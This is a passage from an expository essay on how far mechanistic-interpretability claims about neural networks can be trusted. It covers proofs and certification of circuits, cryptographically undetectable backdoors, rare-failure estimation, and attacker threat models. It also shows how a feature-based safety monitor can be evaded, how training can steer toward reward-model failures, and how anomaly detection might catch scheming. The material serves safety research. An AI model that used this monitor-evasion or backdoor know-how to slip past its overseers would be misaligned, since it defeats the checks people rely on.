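The result also depends on the measure used. The table uses a tolerance of 2 on MNIST for the difference between the two scores. Hadad and colleagues also tried a rule under which the circuit only has to preserve half of the network's lead for the winning digit over the runner-up. Under that rule, 73% of the sampling circuits were robust, but the provable circuits were more than twice as large as the sampling ones (12.0 neurons against 5.2).

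Network size is the main obstacle. The MNIST network, on which each circuit took about ten minutes, has 10,479 parameters, whereas GPT-2 small has 124 million. Exactly verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger networks as verifiers improve.

Some certificates concern the stability of the circuit rather than its match with the network. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) guarantee in *Certified Circuits* that the circuit-finding method will make the same decision about each certified part if someone adds, removes or replaces a few examples in the dataset. They run the method on many random subsets and certify the parts on which it nearly always makes the same choice. Their approach works on GPT-2 small because it needs no verifier. But a circuit can be stable in this sense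 and still disagree with the network on a strange input.

### Proofs that use the explanation

In the attention example, the bound improved from 55% to 38% because the second proof used one more fact about the lists. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* studies how much a bound can improve when the proof uses facts about the network. Its 151 trained transformers find the largest of four numbers in much the same way as the invented network.

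The longest proof runs the network on every list and needs no understanding at all. The shorter ones use the mechanism in three steps:

- *Separate the paths.* The output is the sum of what the attention head copies and a direct contribution from the last number in the list, so the proof can examine these one at a time.
- *Check simpler lists.* Take any list and build all the lists from its numbers that keep its largest and last numbers and use at most one other. If the network is right on all of these, it is also right on the original. The number of lists to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.
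- *Group the small numbers.* The head's attention to a number rises steadily with its size and hardly depends on the last number. The proof can therefore treat all numbers well below the largest as a single case and assume the worst about them.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
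| Also group the small numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the bounds | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Shorter proofs lose more because they assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. *Compact Proofs* describes this as a pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts to whatever values hurt performance most.

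These bounds cover all 16,777,216 lists, including those with repeats, but they bound average accuracy when every list is equally likely. An accuracy of 95.3% allows about 787,000 wrong lists, so one failing list can't contradict the theorem. When run on every list, the networks get only about 13,000 wrong on average. A mistaken explanation can't make the theorem false either, because the proof uses the actual weights. It only leads to a weaker bound or a longer proof, so a short proof of a tight bound is evidence for the explanation behind it. Among proofs of one type, the bound tended to be tighter for networks where the simplified attention rule was more accurate.

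The main obstacle is that the worst case can be far larger than the typical case, as in the earlier example of 10,000 small contributions that typically add up to 0.1 but could reach 10. When *Compact Proofs* approximated each of several matrices separately and assumed that their small errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting accuracy bound useless. There may often be no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

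Later work has used proofs to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) converted its own explanation and earlier explanations of the same networks into proofs, and found that its own explanation gave tighter bounds with less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading explanations from any method this way, using the tightness of the bound to measure accuracy and the length of the proof to measure simplicity.

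People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build one from a crosscoder, a network that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The aim is to bound the model's loss on its training dataset, so even a tight bound would cover no other inputs. The proof carries an error bound $\varepsilon_l$ from layer to layer:

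$$\varepsilon_l\;\le\;K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+e_l ,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that layer $l$ can magnify a difference in its input, and $e_l$ is the error that the features introduce at that layer. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 10.23. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the bound says something about a single perceptron layer but nothing useful about the whole model.

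### Failures that no efficient test can find

The gap between search and proof may be impossible to close for some networks. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a dishonest trainer who hides a backdoor in a classifier. With a secret key, the trainer can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. Nobody without the key can detect the backdoor in a reasonable time (one that grows no faster than a polynomial), provided that certain problems on which cryptographers rely are as hard as they seem. There are two versions of the theorem:

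| | Black-box version | White-box version |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester can do | run the original and the altered classifier on chosen inputs | read all the weights and the training data |
| Classifiers covered | any | two simple kinds built on random features: random Fourier features, and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons |
| What the tester can't do | find a single input on which the two classifiers differ | tell whether the classifier has a backdoor |
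| What must be hard | forging digital signatures | certain lattice problems, or finding a hidden cluster in a random graph |

To apply the black-box version to mechanism claims, suppose an explanation is quick to compute and predicts the original classifier's output on every input. After the trainer alters the classifier, the explanation is wrong about every backdoored input. But a search that compares the explanation with the altered classifier won't find one, because the original and altered classifiers differ on every such input.

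The black-box version doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable to someone who can read the weights, as interpretability researchers usually can. The white-box version does guarantee that, but only for two simple kinds of network. Neither version covers a transformer whose weights the researcher can read, and neither shows that honest training produces such failures.

The white-box version also limits proofs of robustness. If an efficient verifier could certify every clean network of a covered kind as robust to small input changes, it would reveal which networks have a backdoor, because those aren't robust and couldn't be certified. This would contradict the theorem, so any efficient verifier that never certifies a false claim must fail to certify nearly all clean networks. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness.

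Claims about averages are less vulnerable to undetectable backdoors. Backdoored inputs must be extremely rare in the natural data, or a test of ordinary accuracy would expose them. Such a backdoor can therefore refute a claim about every input without refuting a percentile claim about natural data.

### Estimating how rare a failure is

If researchers can find neither a proof nor a counterexample, they can still try to estimate how likely a failure is. Ordinary sampling gives only a loose upper bound. If 65,536 random inputs contain no failure, we can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 22,000 inputs fail. Wu and Hilton try to estimate much smaller probabilities with the same number of runs.

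Wu and Hilton studied transformers with one, two and four layers and asked how often a model's top prediction would be a particular rare token. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions that choose each token independently, such as strings of random English words, so most were gibberish. To measure the true frequencies, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They chose target tokens whose probability of being the top prediction was between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

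One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution $q$ in which failures are common, and corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x\text{ fails}]\right].$$

For the attention claim, we could sample only from the 882 lists that consist of two consecutive numbers, such as 40, 41, 40, 40. About two in seven of these fail. Each list is 882/16,777,216 times as likely under the original distribution as under the new one, so we multiply the failure rate by that fraction and get the correct rate for the original distribution, about 1 in 67,000. This works because all 252 failures are among the 882 lists. If there were another type of failure that the new distribution never produced, the estimate would be too low, and we couldn't tell from the data.

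The other family, activation extrapolation, can estimate how often a model fails without finding a failing input. Suppose a failure requires two internal signals, each of which occurs in one input in 1,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs will contain about 66 examples of each signal but probably none of both together. If the signals are independent, we can multiply their frequencies to estimate that both occur together in one input in a million. Wu and Hilton's main method of this kind splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines them across samples, so $n$ runs yield $n^2$ artificial combinations.

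Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling tended to be more accurate. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling is at least as hard as searching for a failure, and if it finds no failure, its estimate is likely to be zero.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often happens for the rarest targets. It also finds that extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events, because uncorrelated activations needn't be independent. As an alternative, it breaks the probability into a chain of larger ones. A one-in-a-billion event could be the last of nine levels, each reached by one in ten inputs from the level before.

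None of these studies estimates the mismatch between an explanation and a network, but their methods would need only a small extension to do so. Wu and Hilton define their problem for any yes-or-no property of a model's output. Whether a circuit's score and its network's score differ by more than $\delta$ is such a property if we join the two into one model, as Hadad and colleagues do. The resulting estimate could support a far stricter percentile claim than ordinary sampling allows, but without the guarantee of a proof.

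It would also hold only for the distribution used to calculate it. The probability of getting one of the 252 failing lists is 1 in 67,000 if all lists are equally likely, but 2 in 7 if people only enter lists of two consecutive numbers, as in the importance-sampling example.

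## Which reading matters when someone chooses inputs to cause harm?

The attention claim fails on 252 lists, or 1 in 67,000, so a user who enters lists at random would rarely enter one of them. But if the invented network ran a public service and a user profited from wrong answers, that user could enter 40, 40, 40, 41 repeatedly and get a wrong answer each time.

Whether this matters depends on what people use the claim for. A researcher who studies how the network usually finds the largest number can work with a claim about the average. So can an engineer tracking down a common error, because the inputs that interest them arrive at their natural rates. An operator who relies on the claim to stop an attacker can't. The attacker picks the input, so it makes no difference how often anyone else would have sent it. The operator has to ask whether the attacker can find and submit at least one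 input on which the claim fails. If $R$ is the set of reachable inputs, the operator needs

$$\forall x\in R:\quad m(x)\le\delta .$$

When someone chooses inputs to cause harm, the universal reading matters, but it must apply to every input they can send, which may be a very different set from the claimed domain. The claim about lists of four different numbers from 0 to 63 is true throughout its domain, but this protects the service only if the service rejects all other lists. Once the input form enforces that rule, users can't send any of the 252 failing lists, and the claim covers everything they can send.

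### From small changes to attackers' capabilities

Research on fooling image classifiers has often assumed that the attacker is given a random natural image and must keep any change within a perturbation budget, a limit on the size of the change under some norm. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in well over fifty papers on defences and argued that they fit hardly any real threat. They define an adversarial example as any input that someone designed to cause a mistake, whatever it looks like.

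One popular motivating example was a stop sign with subtle alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants a crash can simply knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. They propose describing attackers by their goals, their knowledge of the system and what they are free to submit. For the last of these they distinguish five cases:

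| What the attacker may submit | Realistic example |
|---|---|
| a random natural input with changes that nobody could notice | none found |
| a given input with any changes that keep its content | a pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter and still be watchable |
| anything that looks or sounds real to people nearby | an innocent-sounding voicemail that gives orders to a home assistant |
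| anything that carries a certain payload | spam or malware |
| anything at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

A defence against one kind of change can leave a system vulnerable to others. In 2018, the best defence against small changes to MNIST digits had survived many attempts to break it with such changes. It failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues changed only background pixels, by as much as they liked. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also defeated it, usually within about six tries and without access to the weights. Similarly, Hadad and colleagues certified circuits for tiny pixel changes, so their certification doesn't cover an image with a line across it.

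For a mechanism claim, four facts about the attacker determine which inputs are reachable:

- *Access.* Someone with a copy of the weights can study the network in private, while someone without one has to learn from the answers the service gives.
- *Format.* The interface may accept only text, limit its length or reject certain characters.
- *Attempts.* A service may ban an account after one bad request or let it send millions.
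- *Computing power.* This determines how long a search the attacker can run before submitting anything.

Attempts and computing power belong on the list because an attacker can only submit inputs they can find. If the service accepts repeated numbers but bans users after 100 attempts, random guessing will rarely find a failing input, but a user with the weights can compute one offline and submit it on the first attempt. The undetectable backdoors from the last section are an extreme case, since the person with the key can find failing inputs that nobody else could.

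The set also grows over time, because once someone posts a failing input online, anyone can copy it. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, argues that the fraction of the input space made up of errors usually matters less than whether the errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. His example is an attack that computes one altered version of an image in a single step. The set of such images has zero volume, but for most undefended classifiers it is very likely to contain an error. Gilmer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on artificial data, in which an adversary could reliably find errors even when the network misclassified fewer than one in 100 million test inputs.

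### A vector nobody can type and a string anybody can paste

Suppose a search finds that an explanation of a language model fails when one input vector lies halfway between the embeddings of "someone" and "somebody". If users can only give the model text, none of them can enter this vector, because no text produces it.

Suppose the failure occurs on a string of random-looking characters. Such a string would almost never appear in natural text, but someone could copy and paste it in a second.

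| Claim | Failure at the halfway vector | Failure on the nonsense string |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation matches the model on average over natural text | no real effect | no real effect |
| It matches on every sentence in a named collection of articles | not refuted | not refuted |
| It matches on every text that the service accepts | not refuted | refuted |
| It matches on every sequence of embedding vectors | refuted | refuted |

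A security claim about the text box needs the third row, so only the nonsense string defeats it.

The states an attacker can reach can change when the product changes. If the operator adds image uploads, the model may turn each image into vectors that don't match any token, which may make some previously unreachable states reachable. If the developer releases the weights, anyone can feed in any embeddings. But anyone running their own copy can also remove the operator's safeguards, so a claim about those safeguards offers little protection there.

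The nonsense string refutes the claim that the explanation holds on every reachable text, but it isn't necessarily useful to an attacker. If it only makes a circuit and its model give different answers about whether Mary or John gets the milk, it harms nobody. An attacker who wants help with something dangerous faces the same constraint as a spammer, because the text has to convey the request as well as break the explanation. An operator can therefore ask for a claim that covers only harmful reachable inputs, if someone can identify those inputs without relying on the explanation.

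Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate how much the attacker's way in can matter. They study a mathematical model of a layer that stores $m$ on/off features in a vector with $d$ dimensions, where $d$ can be much smaller than $m$. This is called superposition. Only $k$ features are on at once, and the layer has to answer every question of the form "are these two features both on?" The results depend on who chooses what:

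- If the active features are random, a vector with on the order of $k\log m$ dimensions is enough to get every answer right with high probability.
- If someone chooses the active features after seeing how the layer stores them, the requirement rises to the order of $k^2\log m$. With 100 active features, that is about 100 times as many dimensions, ignoring constant factors.
- If someone can alter the stored vector directly, a change with a length of around 1 can produce a wrong answer, even though the vector itself has a length of about $\sqrt{k}$, or 10 in this example.

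An attacker who chooses which features are active is roughly like a user choosing a text, although users choose words and can't switch features on one by one. An attacker who alters the vector resembles someone searching over activations. A layer that is reliable on random inputs can fail against both kinds of attacker, and Li and colleagues conclude that a guarantee based on random inputs is about typical use.

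### A billion inputs and no attacker

Rare failures also matter when nobody means any harm. If each input has a probability $p$ of causing a failure and the service handles $N$ independent inputs, the expected number of failures is $Np$, and the probability of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-Np}.$$

If a failure has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring on each input, a billion inputs will produce one failure on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. Ten billion inputs will produce ten on average, and at least one is almost certain.

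Testing on a sample is unlikely to reveal such a failure in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* that estimating the frequency of an event with probability $p$ can take on the order of $1/p$ samples. The methods from the last section, which Jacob Hilton also presents in the talk *Low probability estimation*, do better than sampling, but their estimates depend on the assumed distribution. Real users mistype words and leave books on their keyboards, so they may still enter a string that never occurs in the test data.

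The damage per failure also matters. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, all 4,096 random trials were free of errors, although the calculated average was about $2.8\times10^{19}$ errors per trial, because on a very rare trial an enormous number of outputs go wrong together. A claim that the average was low would have been badly false even though every test passed. For someone who runs a service at scale, a useful claim combines the probability of a failure with the damage it does. A rare failure may be acceptable if it produces a clumsy sentence, but not if it transfers money to the wrong account.

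An attacker changes this calculation by repeating the input that works. Ordinary users can also change it if one of them finds a failing input by chance and shares it.

### A monitor that watches one feature

Suppose that an operator blocks any request that activates a certain feature inside the model. The safety argument is that this feature is active whenever a dangerous concept is present. If $D$ is the set of reachable requests that contain the concept, $a(x)$ the feature's activation and $\theta$ the alarm threshold, the argument needs

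$$\forall x\in D:\quad a(x)\ge\theta .$$

People or language models usually label a feature by looking at passages on which it is active and describing what these have in common. This can show that the concept is present when the feature is active, but it doesn't show whether the feature misses other cases of the concept. A feature that responded to half of all dangerous requests and to nothing else would get a perfect label by this method, and the monitor would miss the other half. To test the monitor, someone has to start from dangerous requests and count how many fail to activate the feature.

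Imagine that a tester does this with natural examples and the feature is active on 999 out of 1,000. Against people who phrase their requests without thinking about the monitor, the miss rate is 0.1%. If a share $s$ of dangerous requests comes from attackers who reuse one request that the monitor misses, the overall miss rate is

$$(1-s)\times 0.001+s .$$

With $s=1\%$, that is about 1.1%, eleven times the rate in the test. An operator who cares about the overall rate therefore needs to estimate how often attackers will appear. Gilmer and colleagues reprint a similar comparison of image classifiers, in which one defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. If a single successful attack could be catastrophic, the overall rate is the wrong measure, and the operator needs the universal claim.

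The monitor can fail even if the label is correct on all natural data. Natural requests express the concept in familiar ways, which activate this feature along with any other parts of the network that respond to the concept. But the network may not need this feature to understand the request. Other parts may carry the same information, just as other heads in GPT-2 small took over when Wang and colleagues disabled the ones that copy names. The feature would then be like $X_2$ in the equal-inputs puzzle, which is always correct on the data without being the cause. One reachable request that contains the concept without activating the feature is enough to defeat the safety claim, because the operator was relying on more than the feature's behavior on natural data, which the label still describes correctly.

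Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, makes readings of the network's internal state less reliable. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of small networks, considers a simple check for manipulation that compares a model's internal state on a new input with its state on known examples of deception. Unrelated features can overlap when they share dimensions, so a high similarity may have nothing to do with deception.

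A monitor that attackers can evade may still be worth running. According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies often use statistical malware detectors while assuming that a determined attacker could get past them. The detectors still catch known malware from unsophisticated attackers, and they help analysts sort files that have already done damage. If a developer cites a feature monitor in a system card, the safety document published with a new model, readers need to know which of these jobs the monitor is meant to do. They also need to know who chose the test requests, what share the monitor missed, and whether the testers could revise a request after seeing the monitor's output.

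### Training that finds the exceptions

Training can also find failing inputs by accident. Developers often train a language model, called the policy, to produce outputs that get high scores from a second network, called the reward model. Suppose researchers use a circuit to edit the reward model so that its scores fit human values better, and confirm on ordinary outputs that the edit works. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso warn that training may then lead the policy to outputs where the edit fails, though they call this example speculation.

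A small calculation shows why an average claim about the edit might not be enough. Training often includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the policy's original behaviour. If the optimization is perfect, the probability of an output $y$ with score $r(y)$ ends up proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability before training. Suppose that every output scores 8, except for a few bad ones that make up one in a million and score 10 by mistake. Before training, they raise the average score by only 0.000002. With $\beta=0.2$, they make up about 2% of the trained policy's outputs. With $\beta=0.1$, they make up 99.8%.

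Real training is less thorough than this, because it can only reinforce outputs that the policy produces or gradually moves towards. The idea of reachable inputs still applies. The format is whatever the policy can write, the number of attempts is the number of outputs scored during training, and the computing power is the training budget. A policy that writes text can produce nonsense if nonsense scores well, but it can't pass the halfway embedding to the reward model.

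Gilmer and colleagues connect attacks on classifiers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful when it becomes a target. On this view, it makes little difference whether a person or a training process aims at the target. The same problem arises if developers train a model to avoid triggering a feature monitor. That training also changes the model's weights, so the original claim about the feature was about the earlier network, and someone has to test it again on the new one.

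### Listing every feature

One response is to look for claims that hold on every input. *Toy Models of Superposition* argues for this on safety grounds. The goal is to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and the paper suggests listing all of the model's features. With a complete list, we could make claims about every feature and perhaps show that certain kinds of circuit don't exist. The list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for. The paper also suggests that an account of the model on a narrow range of inputs would probably not be enough, because a safety claim needs to hold on the full distribution and outside it.

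If each feature had its own neuron, listing the features would mean listing the neurons. Superposition prevents this, and *Toy Models of Superposition* considers several ways around it:

- Developers could train models without superposition. In the small networks, an extra penalty on activity was enough, but it made them perform worse. The cost would probably be large in a language model, which seems to store many very rare features, such as people whose names come up less than once in a million tokens.
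- Researchers could take an ordinary model and work out afterwards which directions in its activations correspond to features. This leaves performance alone, but nobody knows in advance how many features there are. For a large model, it might mean analysing a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens and finding a thousand or more times as many features as neurons.
- A compromise is to train models with less superposition so that the second method becomes easier.

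In the paper's small networks, superposition disappeared abruptly under certain conditions instead of fading gradually, which gives some reason to hope that it can be removed completely.

The operator needs a claim about every reachable input, and even a complete list of features would not be enough to support one. A hundred on/off features have about $10^{30}$ combinations, and an unusual combination of harmless-looking features could cause harmful behaviour. Ruling out a behaviour therefore requires both the list and an account of how the features interact. It is also hard to show that the list is complete, because a list based on activations from data can omit a feature that only an optimized input activates.

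### Checking each input as it arrives

The alternative is to keep a limited claim and detect the inputs to which it doesn't apply. In the invented network, the service can easily do this by measuring the attention on each list as it arrives and refusing to answer if the largest number gets half or less. This check catches all 252 failing lists, and no attacker can get around it, because it directly measures the condition on which the claim depends.

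Nobody has such a simple condition for a large language model. The Alignment Research Center hopes to find a general substitute, called mechanistic anomaly detection. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the idea with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show over the next hour. It may predict that they will show the diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the model should arrive at it for different reasons.

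Christiano and colleagues define a mechanistic anomaly as an input on which a model does well for a different reason than the one that explains its good performance in training. They give the example of a financial assistant that usually scores well by making sensible decisions, but on one input scores well by laundering money in a way that the scoring doesn't notice. A detector would need a heuristic estimator $\mathbb{G}$, a hypothetical algorithm that makes a best guess about a quantity from a set of arguments $\Pi$. Let $L$ be the model's loss, which is low when it does well. The method has two stages:

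1. Find arguments that explain the low average loss on the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$, so that the estimate $\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[L(x)]\mid\Pi\big)$ is also low.
2. For a new input $x^*$ with a low loss, use the same arguments to estimate that loss, $\mathbb{G}\big(L(x^*)\mid\Pi\big)$. If the estimate is high, the usual reasons don't explain why the model did well, and the detector flags the input.

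The detector checks the mechanism, so it doesn't flag an input merely for looking strange. It could pass a string of random tokens on which the model continues a pattern with its usual induction heads, but it should flag an ordinary sentence that triggers a hidden route. This is an advantage over a filter for unnatural text. The arguments don't have to be proofs or make sense to a person, so they might exist for networks that have no short proof.

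However, nobody has built $\mathbb{G}$ yet. Christiano and colleagues still lack a satisfactory account of how it should combine several arguments or handle arguments chosen to mislead it. They also describe finding $\Pi$ as one of the hardest parts of the approach. A cruder detector could fit a bell-shaped distribution to each layer's usual activations and flag inputs whose activations fall far outside it, but they consider such a model much too simple to explain arbitrary behaviour.

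*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tests practical detectors on "quirky" language models, which behave differently in certain contexts. It concludes that these detectors may already be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably require further advances.

A comment on the forum post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a further difficulty about scheming, where a model hides its real aims. Scheming may not improve performance in training, so a method that looks for explanations of good performance wouldn't obviously cover it. The commenter doesn't see how the method could reliably explain scheming without also spending effort on countless other irrelevant details. Someone at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that the organization had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones.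 ARC is still pursuing the approach. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan, and in *Returning to ARC* Paul Christiano writes that he will spend most of the next six months on the organization's research into finding explanations and using them to detect misalignment.

Against an attacker, a detector needs a universal claim of its own:

$$\forall x\in R:\quad m(x)>\delta\ \Rightarrow\ \text{the detector flags } x .$$

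An attacker now has to find an input that breaks the explanation without triggering the detector. That may be much harder than breaking the explanation alone, but a detector that has only been right on natural data gives no assurance that it is impossible. The detector has more room for error than the explanation because it can flag any doubtful input, but that room is also limited. At a billion inputs, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand means that someone has to review a million harmless inputs or the service has to refuse them.
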